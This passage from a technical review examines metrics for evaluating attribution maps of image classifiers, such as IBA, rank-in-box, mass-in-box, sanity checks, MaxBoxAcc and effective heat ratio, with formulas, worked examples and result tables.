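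In VGG-16, each position in the chosen layer depends on a patch of 60 by 60 pixels in the image, but the attribution map assigns its information to an area of only 8 by 8. Blocking one position therefore doesn't stop the pixels beneath it from influencing the prediction through neighbouring positions.

### The choice of layer

The grid gets coarser in later layers, so the enlarged map gets blurrier. But Zhang, Li and colleagues point out that the normal approximation fits early layers badly, which makes the bound overestimate the information more. The search then adds too much noise. In a photograph of a broom, the map from the deeper layer marks the broom, while the map from the first layer spreads the information almost evenly over the image.

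Their solution, InputIBA, puts a bottleneck on the pixels. It first runs ordinary IBA at a deep layer, then looks for noise on the image that produces the same distribution of values in that layer, and uses the result to approximate $P(Z)$ in a final search at the input. The maps are much finer, but each takes 24 seconds on VGG-16. Zhang, Li and colleagues also tried ordinary IBA on a recurrent network that classifies film reviews, and found that it gave high attribution to every word. Schulz and colleagues had written that IBA supports any network architecture. The search may well run on any architecture, but the map makes sense only if positions in the chosen layer correspond to places in the input.

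Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* that the choice of layer matters even when all layers have the same grid. For a photograph of a tennis racket, IBA at an early layer of a vision transformer marked the person holding the racket, and deeper layers increasingly marked the racket itself. If the box were drawn around the racket, the localisation score would depend heavily on the layer. No layer was consistently best by deletion or insertion scores either. Averaging the maps from all layers helped, but only on images that the network classified with high confidence. Their method instead inserts noise at several layers and uses one shared $\lambda$ per image patch, so a patch gets a low score only if its information is unnecessary at all of those layers.

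### Counting top-ranked pixels in the box

For the localisation test, Schulz and colleagues used ImageNet validation images whose bounding box covers less than 33% of the image, 11,849 in all. If the box $B$ contains $n$ pixels and $T_n$ is the set of the $n$ pixels with the highest attribution, the rank-in-box score is

$$s = \frac{|T_n \cap B|}{n}$$

The evaluator has no threshold to tune, because the size of the box determines how many pixels count. Since $T_n$ and $B$ have the same size, their intersection over union (IoU) is $s/(2-s)$, and the usual IoU threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a score of two thirds.

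The random map's score of 0.167 is the average share of the image that the boxes cover. If a box contains $n$ of an image's $N$ pixels, each of a random map's top $n$ pixels has an $n/N$ chance of falling in the box, so the map's average score is $n/N$. For a box of 8,400 pixels in an image of 50,176, about 1,400 of the top 8,400 pixels fall in the box on average, which gives a score of 0.167.

At the other end of the scale, a perfect map need not score 1. Suppose a map gives every pixel of the object the same high value and every other pixel zero, and the object fills a share $f$ of its box. The object supplies only $fn$ of the top $n$ pixels. The other $(1-f)n$ have to come from tied background pixels, most of which lie outside the box. If the evaluator breaks ties at random, the expected score is

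$$s = f + \frac{(1-f)^2\, b}{1 - fb}$$

where $b$ is the box's share of the image. For a disc in a box of average size, this gives 0.79. For a fishing rod held at an angle that fills a tenth of its box, it gives 0.24, barely above the random map. A blurry blob around the rod would score much better than the exact outline, because it fills the box. The 33% rule excludes large boxes, but it does nothing about empty space within small ones.

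The table shows most of their results. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the image, and Guided Grad-CAM combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Gradient, signed | 0.259 | 0.276 |
| Gradient, magnitude | 0.363 | 0.393 |
| Occlusion, 14-by-14 patches | 0.341 | 0.358 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.388 | 0.373 |
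| Integrated gradients | 0.372 | 0.396 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.439 | 0.399 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.465 | 0.399 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, better setting | – | 0.441 |
| IBA, readout | 0.484 | 0.437 |
| IBA, per image, $\beta = 10/k$ | 0.620 | 0.593 |

Per-image IBA leads the best rival by 0.152 on both networks. That rival is Guided Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 and layer-wise relevance propagation on VGG-16. The lead doesn't depend on a lucky choice of $\beta$, since the scores at $1/k$ and $100/k$ range from 0.566 to 0.606, still well above every rival. Schulz and colleagues also gave layer-wise relevance propagation an advantage by adding a second setting of it because that setting did better on this test. The readout version of IBA has no such lead, and on VGG-16 it falls slightly behind.

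Part of the margin may come from the texture of the maps. Gradient maps are speckled, so many pixels inside the object have low values and rank below stray pixels elsewhere, which keeps them out of the top $n$. Grad-CAM's map is too coarse on ResNet-50, where it has only 7 by 7 cells and an average box covers about eight of them. IBA's 28 by 28 grid is fine enough to follow a small box and smooth enough to fill it. Schulz and colleagues ran the other methods with their inventors' suggested settings. Blurring the gradient maps first, as had been common in the pointing game, would have shown how much of the gap was due to smoothness.

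Schulz et al. also considered a mass-in-box score, which divides the attribution inside the box by the total attribution in the image. They rejected it because a few pixels with extreme values dominated the sum, which made the plain gradient the best method on ResNet-50. As an invented example, take an image of 50,176 pixels with a box of 8,400, where one pixel in the box has an attribution of 100,000 and every other pixel in the image has 1. The mass-in-box score is 108,399/150,175, or 0.72, even though the map gives the same value to all but one pixel.

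Their reason is sensible, but they partly judge a score by whether the expected method wins. The gradient had also done fairly well in the pointing game, which uses only the highest pixel, so its extreme values may often lie on the object. The rank-in-box score discards this information because it counts the top $n$ pixels equally. Zhang, Li and colleagues object that it also ignores how attribution is distributed outside the box, and they propose the effective heat ratio (EHR), which uses many thresholds.

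### Removing tiles in both directions

Besides the box test, Schulz and colleagues measured how well each map predicts the effect of removing parts of the image. They divide the image into tiles of 8 by 8 or 14 by 14 pixels, rank the tiles by their total attribution, and replace them one at a time with a constant value. They do this twice, once starting with the most relevant tile and once with the least relevant. The classifier's output goes through a rescaling:

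$$s(x) = \frac{p(y|x) - b}{t_1 - b}$$

Here $p(y|x)$ is the class probability for the altered image, $t_1$ is the average top probability on intact images, and $b$ is the average output on fully altered ones. The degradation score is the area between the two curves.

Suppose the rescaled output, measured at the start and after each quarter of the tiles, is 1, 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0 when the most relevant tiles go first, and 1, 1, 0.9, 0.6, 0 when the least relevant go first. The areas under the curves are 0.25 and 0.75, so the score is 0.5. A random ranking scores zero on average because the two orders are then equally good, and a reversed ranking scores below zero.

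Using both orders addresses a weakness of ordinary removal curves. When the most relevant tiles are removed first, a map can score well merely by finding tiles whose replacement disrupts the network's prediction, even if they contain little evidence. Removing the least relevant tiles first rewards maps that identify a region sufficient for classification. Samek and colleagues had already defined the gap between the two curves as the "area between perturbation curves" in 2015. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *A unified view of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, had also removed features in both orders, mainly to test whether the signs of the attributions were meaningful. The rescaling by Schulz and colleagues makes the results easier to compare across networks.

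| Method | ResNet-50, 8-pixel tiles | ResNet-50, 14-pixel tiles | VGG-16, 8-pixel tiles | VGG-16, 14-pixel tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient, signed | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Gradient, magnitude | 0.287 | 0.305 | 0.326 | 0.362 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.491 | 0.515 | 0.460 | 0.493 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.541 | 0.510 | 0.517 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.577 | 0.555 | 0.576 |
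| IBA, readout | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.490 | 0.536 |
| IBA, per image, $\beta = 1/k$ | 0.573 | 0.573 | 0.581 | 0.583 |
| IBA, per image, $\beta = 10/k$ | 0.572 | 0.571 | 0.582 | 0.585 |

The signed gradient does no better than chance, presumably because positive and negative values cancel when summed within a tile. Per-image IBA scores highest in three of the four columns. Guided Grad-CAM scores highest in the fourth, ResNet-50 with 14-pixel tiles, where it beats IBA by 0.004 at $\beta = 1/k$ and by 0.006 at the recommended $\beta = 10/k$. IBA's leads over Guided Grad-CAM in the other three columns are also small, from 0.008 to 0.027.

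Tuning could account for margins of this size. Schulz and colleagues tuned IBA's settings by grid search on the degradation score, but left the other methods at their suggested settings. The values they list for the learning rate, $\beta$, the number of iterations, the batch size and the smoothing allow 3,024 combinations. The box result is more convincing in this respect, because they did not tune IBA on boxes.

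Guided Grad-CAM ranks tiles by their effect on the classifier nearly as well as IBA does, but it scores 0.152 lower in the box test with ResNet-50. So most of IBA's lead in the box test probably doesn't come from greater faithfulness, at least as the degradation score measures it. That score is also flawed, because images with constant-coloured tiles are as unfamiliar to the classifier as those in earlier removal tests.

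### Sensitivity-n and randomised weights

A removal curve depends only on the order of the attributions, not on their size. Ancona and colleagues proposed a stricter property, sensitivity-$n$. A method satisfies it if, for every set of $n$ pixels, the attributions in the set add up to the drop in the class score when those pixels become zero. They proved that the methods they studied satisfy it for every $n$ only if the model behaves linearly. Suppose a photograph shows two seals, and either one is enough for a score of 10. Removing one seal changes nothing, so each seal's attributions must add up to zero. But removing both lowers the score by 10, so the attributions of the two seals together must add up to 10, which is impossible if each seal's total is zero.

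The test therefore measures correlation instead of equality. For each $n$, Schulz and colleagues drew 100 random sets of pixels for each of 1,000 images and correlated the total attribution in each set with the drop in the class score. When they masked pixels individually, all methods had correlations below 0.1, too low to tell the methods apart. Masking 8-by-8 tiles instead raised the correlations to about 0.3. Occlusion with patches of the same size had a perfect correlation for small $n$, because it computes exactly what the test measures. Per-image IBA at $\beta = 10/k$ did best on both networks once the masks covered more than about 2,000 pixels, or 4% of the image (the paper gives the share as 2%). Schulz, Sixt and colleagues provide separate programs for this test, the box test and the degradation test in *IBA paper code*.

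The last check changes the network instead of the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down to the input. If an attribution map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned. In their experiments, the gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not.

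Schulz and colleagues repeated the check on 200 images and compared the maps by structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. Randomising only the final layer lowered the average similarity by around 0.4 for IBA, and by more for SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation produced similar maps even with much of the network randomised, so Schulz and colleagues concluded that these methods do not explain the prediction faithfully.

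That conclusion was probably too strong. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients in a test of how blurring parts of the image affected the output. The degradation table shows a similar gap on ResNet-50, where guided backpropagation scores 0.491 and the magnitude of the gradient scores 0.287.

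Binder and colleagues give two reasons for the disagreement. One is that the similarity measure favours noisy maps. For two patches $A$ and $B$ from the same place in two maps, SSIM multiplies a comparison of their average values by the factor

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B) + c}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + c}$$

where $c$ is a constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance near zero, so this factor is small and the maps count as very different. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh noise each time would pass with an excellent score.

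The other reason is that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If those layers hardly respond to a lake's smooth surface, the lake has little effect on the output whatever the upper layers do, and a faithful map should give it a low value before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised the upper part of VGG-16, the lake and the grass in their examples remained irrelevant. In a ResNet, connections that skip the randomised layers also carry much of the original signal to the output.

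The outcome of the sanity check can even depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes custom tasks in which each image contains several objects but only one determines the label. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation pass the check on these tasks. Binder and colleagues accept that a good map should depend on the network's weights, but they advise against using the check to rank methods.

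## 2020 to 2021: scoring by rank, by mass and across thresholds

The rank-in-box score of Schulz and colleagues needs no tuned threshold, but it uses only one cutoff per image and ignores how large the attributions are. Between 2019 and 2021, other researchers proposed scores that add up the attributions or cover many thresholds. Some of these scores rank the explanation methods differently, so a paper's comparison of methods can depend on which score it reports.

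### Adding up the attribution in the box

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, extended the pointing game from the highest pixel to the whole map. If $x_p$ is the attribution of pixel $p$ and $B$ is the box, their "energy-based pointing game" is

$$\text{mass} = \frac{\sum_{p \in B} x_p}{\sum_{p} x_p}$$

Schulz and colleagues rejected this mass-in-box score because a few extreme pixels can dominate it. It has no threshold, but it needs a map without negative values. A map that gives every pixel the same value scores the fraction of the image that the box covers.

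Their method, Score-CAM, uses each channel of a late layer as a mask over the image. It weights the channel by how strongly the classifier responds to the masked image, so it needs no gradients. For the test, they used VGG-16 and 500 ImageNet validation images with a single box for the target class, leaving out images in which the object covers more than half the area.

| Method | Attribution inside the box (%) |
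|---|---|
| RISE | 36.3 |
| Gradient | 41.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 42.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 44.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 48.1 |
| Grad-CAM++, a variant with different weights | 49.3 |
| Learned mask of Fong and Vedaldi | 56.1 |
| Score-CAM | 63.7 |

They left out guided backpropagation on the ground that it works like an edge detector, and they report no trivial baseline.

The learned mask comes second here, although it did poorly in the pointing game and only moderately in the box-fitting test. A compact mask on a dog's face gets a full score because all its attribution is inside the dog's box. RISE comes last, although it had beaten the gradient by about ten points in the pointing game with the same network. This is probably because RISE averages random masks, which gives even irrelevant pixels a sizeable positive value. Suppose the box covers a quarter of the image, and a map gives pixels inside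 it a value of 2 and all others 1. The score is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.75), or 0.4. Subtracting 1 from every pixel raises the score to 1 without changing the pixels' order. Many methods have no natural zero, so this score partly depends on where the programmer sets it.

The result is similar for object detectors. *G-CAME* (2023) compares its own method with D-RISE, which adapts RISE to detectors. In the pointing game, G-CAME scores 98% and D-RISE 86%, a modest gap, but when scored by mass, G-CAME gets more than 65% and D-RISE 18.4%.

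Later papers did not reproduce Score-CAM's large lead. *Shap-CAM* (2022) reports the same score on 2,000 randomly chosen ImageNet validation images, also with VGG-16. Grad-CAM gets 39.95% and Score-CAM 40.10%, which reduces the lead from 15.6 points to 0.15. The different images are unlikely to explain this, because if the new sample included large objects, scores should have risen, but Score-CAM's fell by more than 23 points. The two groups more likely computed or rescaled the maps differently, so comparing mass-in-box figures between papers is risky. *SS-CAM* (2020), which tests a smoothed version of Score-CAM, also found only small margins, with its own method ahead on two of three networks.

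### Mass and rank on segmentation masks

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, defined a pair of scores for rendered scenes in which the relevant object is known. For a mask $G$ of $K$ pixels, with $T_K$ the $K$ pixels of highest attribution, the scores are

$$\text{relevance mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{p \in G} x_p}{\sum_{p} x_p}, \qquad \text{relevance rank accuracy} = \frac{|T_K \cap G|}{K}$$

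Relevance mass accuracy is the energy-based pointing game with a mask in place of the box. Relevance rank accuracy applies the formula of Schulz and colleagues, $|T_n \cap B|/n$, to a mask. The change of target matters most for thin objects. Under the rank formula, a map that marks a slanted fishing rod exactly scores 1 against the rod's mask but only about 0.24 against its box, which is mostly background.

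Arras and colleagues wanted to replace IoU, which gives higher scores to maps that cover the whole object even though a classifier may rely on only part of it. Their mass score avoids this problem. They write that their rank score does too, but this is hardly true, because the rank score reaches 1 only if the top $K$ pixels are exactly the object.

If a dog covers a tenth of the image and a map marks only its face, a fifth of the dog's area, with zero everywhere else, the mass score is 1. For the rank score, the face supplies a fifth of the top $K$ pixels, and the other four fifths come from pixels tied at zero. The published definition lists the top pixels in strictly decreasing order, so it doesn't cover ties. If the evaluator breaks them at random, the expected rank score is about 0.27. Real maps seldom have so many ties, but the rank score still depends heavily on how a method ranks the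 parts of the object to which it assigns low values.

Both scores also need one non-negative number per pixel, while most methods return a value for each of the three colour channels. For a pixel with channel values of 3, −2 and 0, adding the values gives 1 and adding their magnitudes gives 5. Arras and colleagues found no agreed rule for combining the channels, so they tried ten and reported the best result for each method and score. Their figures therefore show how well a method can score with a favourable rule, which a user without annotated masks could not identify.

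### A small map scored four ways

Two maps of 4 by 4 cells, each with a box covering four cells, illustrate the difference between rank and mass. In the "even" map, each cell in the box has attribution 1 and each cell outside has 0.25. In the "spiky" map, one cell in the box has 100, the other three have 0, and each cell outside has 1.

| Score | Even map | Spiky map |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | hit | hit |
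| Rank-in-box | 1 | 0.25 |
| Mass-in-box | 4/7 = 0.57 | 100/112 = 0.89 |
| Average precision | 1 | 0.44 |

Rank-in-box gives the even map a perfect score, although three sevenths of the attribution lies outside the box. Mass-in-box scores the spiky map higher, although three quarters of the box has no attribution. Which map should score higher depends on what the attribution values mean. If an attribution of 100 stands for a hundred times the effect of an attribution of 1, the spiky map has located nearly everything that matters, but if the 100 is an accident of a noisy gradient, we learn little about the object from the map.

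Rescaling a map without changing the order of its pixels also leaves rank-in-box the same, but it can change mass-in-box. Squaring the even map raises its mass-in-box from 0.57 to 0.84, and subtracting its minimum instead raises it to 1. Arras and colleagues tested squared gradients alongside plain ones, and programs often subtract the minimum before they display a map.

Average precision, the last row of the table, comes from research on weakly supervised localisation, where the arbitrary threshold had caused the most trouble.

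### The best threshold for a whole dataset

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, kept the old box-fitting test but stopped experimenters from picking the threshold. They rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, and then compute, for a threshold $\tau$ and a required overlap $\delta$,

$$\text{BoxAcc}(\tau, \delta) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{IoU}(\text{box}(s_n, \tau), B_n) \ge \delta\big]$$

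$$\text{MaxBoxAcc}(\delta) = \max_\tau \text{BoxAcc}(\tau, \delta)$$

Here $s_n$ is the map for the labelled class of image $n$, and $\text{box}(s_n, \tau)$ is the tightest box around the largest connected region above the threshold $\tau$. Each method is scored at its own best $\tau$, which is the same for all $N$ images. They set $\delta$ to 0.5.

With a fixed threshold, a method can score higher without producing better maps. Suppose CAM gives a duck's head a score of 1 and its body 0.15, and a new training method raises the body to 0.25. At the usual threshold of 0.2, the new box covers the whole duck and the old one covers only the head. At 0.1, CAM's box would also have covered the whole duck. Choe and colleagues found this pattern in hide-and-seek, which blanks out random patches of the training images, and in adversarial complementary learning (ACoL), which trains part of the network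 to classify without the most distinctive regions. Both methods spread the map over more of the object, but at the best threshold their boxes were not necessarily better.

They compared CAM with five such training methods on three networks. For each combination of method, network and dataset, they drew 30 random settings and chose among them using a small set of annotated images. The figures below are averages over the networks. CUB is a collection of bird photographs. OpenImages has masks and is scored by average precision.

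| | ImageNet (%) | CUB (%) | OpenImages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blob at the image centre | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 |
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 |
| Largest average gain by a later method | +0.3 | +2.0 | +0.4 |
| Network trained on the annotated images | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 |

No single method produced all three gains. Averaged over the datasets, the best method beat CAM by 0.2 points. Published accuracy had meanwhile risen by 5.1 points on ImageNet and 12.9 points on CUB.

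It is harder to say how much of the published gain came from tuning. The older scores also required the right class, so they aren't on the same scale, and Choe and colleagues list differences in training, such as batch size and learning rate, among the possible causes. But tuning alone could produce gains of this size, because an experimenter who checks many settings against test boxes will eventually find a good one. Across the 30 random settings on CUB, the standard deviation of the score was 11.9 points for ACoL and 9.8 for another method. Two thirds of the random settings on CUB did worse than the blob at the centre.

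The last row of the table supports the same point. A network trained directly on the few annotated images per class, which the other methods used only to choose their settings, beat all of them on average. Annotated boxes are evidently so informative that using them even for tuning gives a method significant help.

Localisation scores also depend on when training stops. Localisation often peaks before the classifier has finished learning and fluctuates a lot early in training, so Choe and colleagues later advised against reporting the best snapshot. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) measured the effect of how the snapshot is selected. With CAM on CUB, MaxBoxAcc was 70.4% when the snapshot was selected using annotated boxes and 33.0% when it was selected by classification accuracy.

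Choe and colleagues tested ways of training a classifier. They did not test gradient or perturbation methods, which explain a network that is already trained. The lesson about equal tuning also applies to those methods, but the finding of no progress since CAM is limited to the training methods they tested.

Finding the best $\tau$ requires annotated boxes. *Weakly Supervised Object Localization via Transformer with Implicit Spatial Calibration* (2022) adopts MaxBoxAcc but computes it on a separate set of bird photographs, arguing that choosing a threshold with the test set's boxes violates the principle of weak supervision. This precaution matters for a system that has to find objects in practice, but less for comparing maps, since every method's threshold is chosen with the same boxes.

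The score still depends on the rescaling. In the spiky map, the cell at 100 pushes every other cell to 0.01 or below, so any threshold that works for ordinary maps will exclude them. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) treats the rescaling rule as a separate choice and proposes a rule with a percentile that has to be set on annotated images.

Choe and colleagues' revised version, MaxBoxAccV2, averages the results for $\delta$ of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. It also uses the best match among all the boxes that a map yields, instead of only the box around the largest region.

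For datasets with masks they avoid boxes altogether. At each threshold they compute precision, the share of selected pixels that lie on the object, and recall, the share of the object's pixels selected. Pixel average precision (PxAP) combines the two over all thresholds:

$$\text{PxAP} = \sum_l \text{PxPrec}(\tau_l)\,\big(\text{PxRec}(\tau_l) - \text{PxRec}(\tau_{l-1})\big)$$

In the spiky map, the highest threshold selects only the cell at 100, giving a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25. Lowering the threshold to 1 adds twelve background cells and leaves recall unchanged. At 0, every cell is selected, so precision is 0.25 and recall is 1. PxAP is therefore 1 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.44. For a single image, PxAP depends only on the order of the pixels, so it avoids relying on a single threshold but still ignores the magnitude of the values. The software toolkit InterpretDL computes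 average precision, as well as precision and recall at a fixed fraction of the map's maximum.

### Effective heat ratios

Attribution researchers had also begun to use many thresholds. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, played the pointing game with all pixels above a threshold and plotted the share of hits as the threshold fell. They label the axis "energy", but it shows the percentage of positive pixels selected, not the share of attribution. Guided Grad-CAM led when the threshold admitted fewer than 67% of the positive pixels and their own method led beyond that, so the ranking depended on the threshold.

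The random baseline scored near zero throughout, which is odd because random points should land in a box in proportion to its size. The actual count may have been stricter than the printed formula.

Zhang, Li and colleagues wanted a score that uses both many thresholds and the size of the attributions. They had developed InputIBA, which moves the bottleneck from a deep layer to the pixels, and they presented finer maps as its main advantage. A first search, which uses a pair of competing networks, produces a noise mask $\lambda_G$ on the image. This mask sets the penalty for letting each pixel through in the final search, whose result $\Lambda$ serves as the attribution map. The formula for the information reduces to that of the original IBA where $\lambda_G$ is 0, and the penalty is zero where $\lambda_G$ is 1, whatever the value of $\Lambda$. The final search can therefore keep pixels that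 the important deep features depend on with little penalty, while the larger penalty on other pixels pushes it to suppress them.

Their score, the effective heat ratio (EHR), sets thresholds at quantiles of the map from 0 to 1. At each threshold, it divides the attribution inside the box by the number of pixels above the threshold in the whole image. The final score is the area under the curve of these ratios. The attribution presumably includes only pixels above the threshold, since otherwise the ratio would rise sharply as fewer pixels remained. For a map of zeros and ones, the ratio is precision.

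Zhang, Li and colleagues argue for EHR with three synthetic maps of an object that fills a box covering 25% of the image. The "clean" map has 1 inside the box and 0 outside. The "leaky" map has 1 inside and 0.25 outside, like the even map above. The "faint" map has 0.25 inside and 0 outside. Rank-in-box gives all three a perfect score. They report that EHR gives the clean map 1.0 and the other two substantially less.

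The definition in the text doesn't produce this result, because of ties. Three quarters of the clean map's pixels are tied at 0, so every quantile below 0.75 is 0. If "above" includes pixels equal to the threshold, the whole image counts at those quantiles, and the clean map gets only 0.44. If "above" is strict, the clean map can get 1, but the leaky map also gets 1, because its background equals the threshold and is excluded. The published ordering therefore needs a further rule, and the table gives two that would work. One places thresholds at values from 0 to 1 instead of at quantiles and uses a strict comparison. The other computes quantiles after discarding pixels at zero.

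| Map | Rank-in-box | Mass-in-box | EHR, thresholds on values | EHR, zeros discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaky | 1 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Faint | 1 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

Normalisation is a more serious problem. Dividing each map by its maximum makes the faint map identical to the clean one, and subtracting the minimum as well makes all three identical. The synthetic scores therefore can't come from maps rescaled in this way. But real comparisons need a common scale, because different methods produce attributions in different units, and multiplying a map by ten can multiply its EHR by ten. The paper doesn't state how the program treats ties or rescales maps, and the guide to the program, CAMP-eXplain-AI's *InputIBA*, refers readers to the evaluation folder. It is therefore unclear whether EHR separates clean maps from faint ones outside the synthetic example.

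It is also debatable whether the score should separate them. The faint map is worse only if attribution values have an absolute scale, so that 0.25 means less importance than 1. For most methods, only the proportions within a map are meaningful, so the clean and faint maps are the same explanation. The leaky map is different, but mass-in-box already detects that without thresholds.

### How the score changes the ranking

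With VGG-16, IBA does much better than guided backpropagation by rank-in-box but worse by EHR. The table compares the four methods that have both scores. The rank-in-box figures come from Schulz and colleagues, and the rest come from Zhang, Li and colleagues. A lower deletion score is better.

| Method | Rank-in-box | EHR | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA | 0.593 | 0.356 | 0.713 | 0.090 |
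| Grad-CAM | 0.399 | 0.283 | 0.703 | 0.133 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.155 | 0.358 | 0.210 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.373 | 0.421 | 0.529 | 0.132 |

Guided backpropagation moves from last place to first. The image sets differed, with Schulz and colleagues using 11,849 images and Zhang, Li and colleagues using 1,000 for EHR. But both groups used ImageNet images with boxes covering less than 33% of the area, and the EHR gap between the two methods is about nine times its standard error, so chance in sampling is unlikely to explain the change. The two groups may have processed the maps differently, which could account for some of it.

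The shape of the maps probably explains most of the difference. Guided backpropagation draws thin edges, and rank-in-box penalises the gaps between them, just as it penalises the gaps in speckled gradient maps. At high thresholds only the strongest edges remain, and the ratio is good if those lie on the object. IBA's map is a smooth blob on a coarse grid, and it extends past the edge of the box. Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute the lower scores of IBA and Grad-CAM to low resolution.

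They present EHR as a measure of fine detail and of how well people can interpret a map. They don't take it as proof that guided backpropagation is the better explanation, and their other tests suggest that it isn't. IBA beats guided backpropagation on insertion and deletion. In a remove-and-retrain test on small images, accuracy held up until 70% of the pixels that guided backpropagation ranked highest had been removed. InputIBA had the best EHR, 0.476. Extremal perturbations tied with guided backpropagation at 0.421, but the experimenters set the area of the perturbations to 10% of the image for this test alone, because the boxes were small.

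A cleaner comparison keeps the images and the network fixed and changes only the score. In *The Weighting Game*, Raatikainen and Rahtu (2022) computed mass on COCO's segmentation masks. For each pair of image and class, they widened the class's mask slightly with a 9-by-9 kernel, then divided the attribution inside it by the total attribution. They averaged this score over all pairs and ran the pointing game on the same maps. The figures below are for ResNet-50. XGrad-CAM, Ablation-CAM and Layer-CAM are further variants of Grad-CAM.

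| Method | Weighting game (%) | Pointing game (%) | Weighting game, small objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 30.5 | 38.0 | 11.9 |
| XGrad-CAM | 30.5 | 38.0 | 11.9 |
| Guided backpropagation | 24.5 | 25.9 | 8.40 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.1 | 29.3 | 4.74 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 20.4 | 29.8 | 5.29 |
| Layer-CAM | 20.3 | 28.8 | 5.20 |

Guided backpropagation ranks third by mass and last by pointing. Its maps are sparse, so little attribution falls on the background. Grad-CAM++ produces broad blobs that peak on the object more often but also cover a lot of background. On objects smaller than a tenth of the image (last column), even the best methods put only about an eighth of their attribution on the target. A uniform map would score below roughly 10% on these objects, depending on how much the widening adds. Three of the six methods score around 5%, so they may be no better than a uniform map.

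Raatikainen and Rahtu also show single images on which the pointing game is misleading. A map for "zebra" has 61.6% of its mass on the zebra, and a map for "person" has only 14.7% on the person, yet both count as hits. Maps for "horse" and "boat" have 64.6% and 52.6% of their mass on the target but count as misses, because each peak falls just outside the mask. The 15-pixel margin in the original pointing game would turn some of these near misses into hits, but the map for "person" would still count as a hit with most of its mass outside the person.

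## 2019 to 2024: tests in which the relevant region is known

Changing the formula of a localisation score doesn't help if the classifier relied on something outside the annotated object. From 2019 onwards, several groups stopped using natural object boxes and built their own images, training data or networks, so that they knew which region could affect the output. The simplest tests put several photographs side by side and leave the classifier as it is. Others cut connections inside the network, or train a new one on images whose labels follow a known rule.

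### Photographs in a grid

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, arranged nine photographs of different classes in a 3-by-3 grid, gave the grid to a classifier as one image, and asked each attribution method to explain one class at a time. If $A^+(p)$ is the attribution of pixel $p$, with negative values set to zero, the score for the class whose photograph fills cell $I_c$ is

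$$s_c = \frac{\sum_{p \in I_c} A^+(p)}{\sum_{p} A^+(p)}$$

Later papers call this the grid pointing game, although it uses the whole map rather than only its highest point. It is the mass-in-box score with a grid cell in place of the box. A map with all its positive attribution in the right cell scores 1, and a uniform map scores $1/n^2$ on an $n$-by-$n$ grid, or 0.11 on the 3-by-3 grid here. Since the cell contains the whole photograph, a map that highlights a locomotive's rails scores as well as one that highlights its engine.

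If a classifier can't recognise a photograph on its own, an explanation method has little to find in that photograph's cell. Böhle and colleagues therefore kept only the photographs with the highest scores for their own class, 500 from CIFAR-10 and 250 from TinyImageNet, two collections of small images. The classifier was their own CoDA-Net, which computes each class score as a sum of pixel contributions. Maps of those contributions scored higher than all the other methods on both collections. The comparison was fair in that every method explained the same network, but training pushes this network's weights to align with the patterns that distinguish the classes, so the ranking may be different for an ordinary classifier.

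The Focus score, from Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, uses 2-by-2 mosaics. Two of the four photographs belong to the target class and the other two come from other classes, all in random positions. The score is the share of positive attribution that lies on the two target photographs:

$$F = \frac{R(\text{img}_1) + R(\text{img}_2)}{R(\text{mosaic})}$$

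where $R$ adds up the positive attribution in a region. A uniform map scores 0.5. The table gives the average over 10,000 ImageNet mosaics.

| Method | AlexNet | VGG16 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.787 | 0.843 | 0.879 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.735 | 0.791 | 0.881 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.602 | 0.628 | 0.689 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.534 | 0.564 | 0.608 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.519 | 0.543 | 0.583 |

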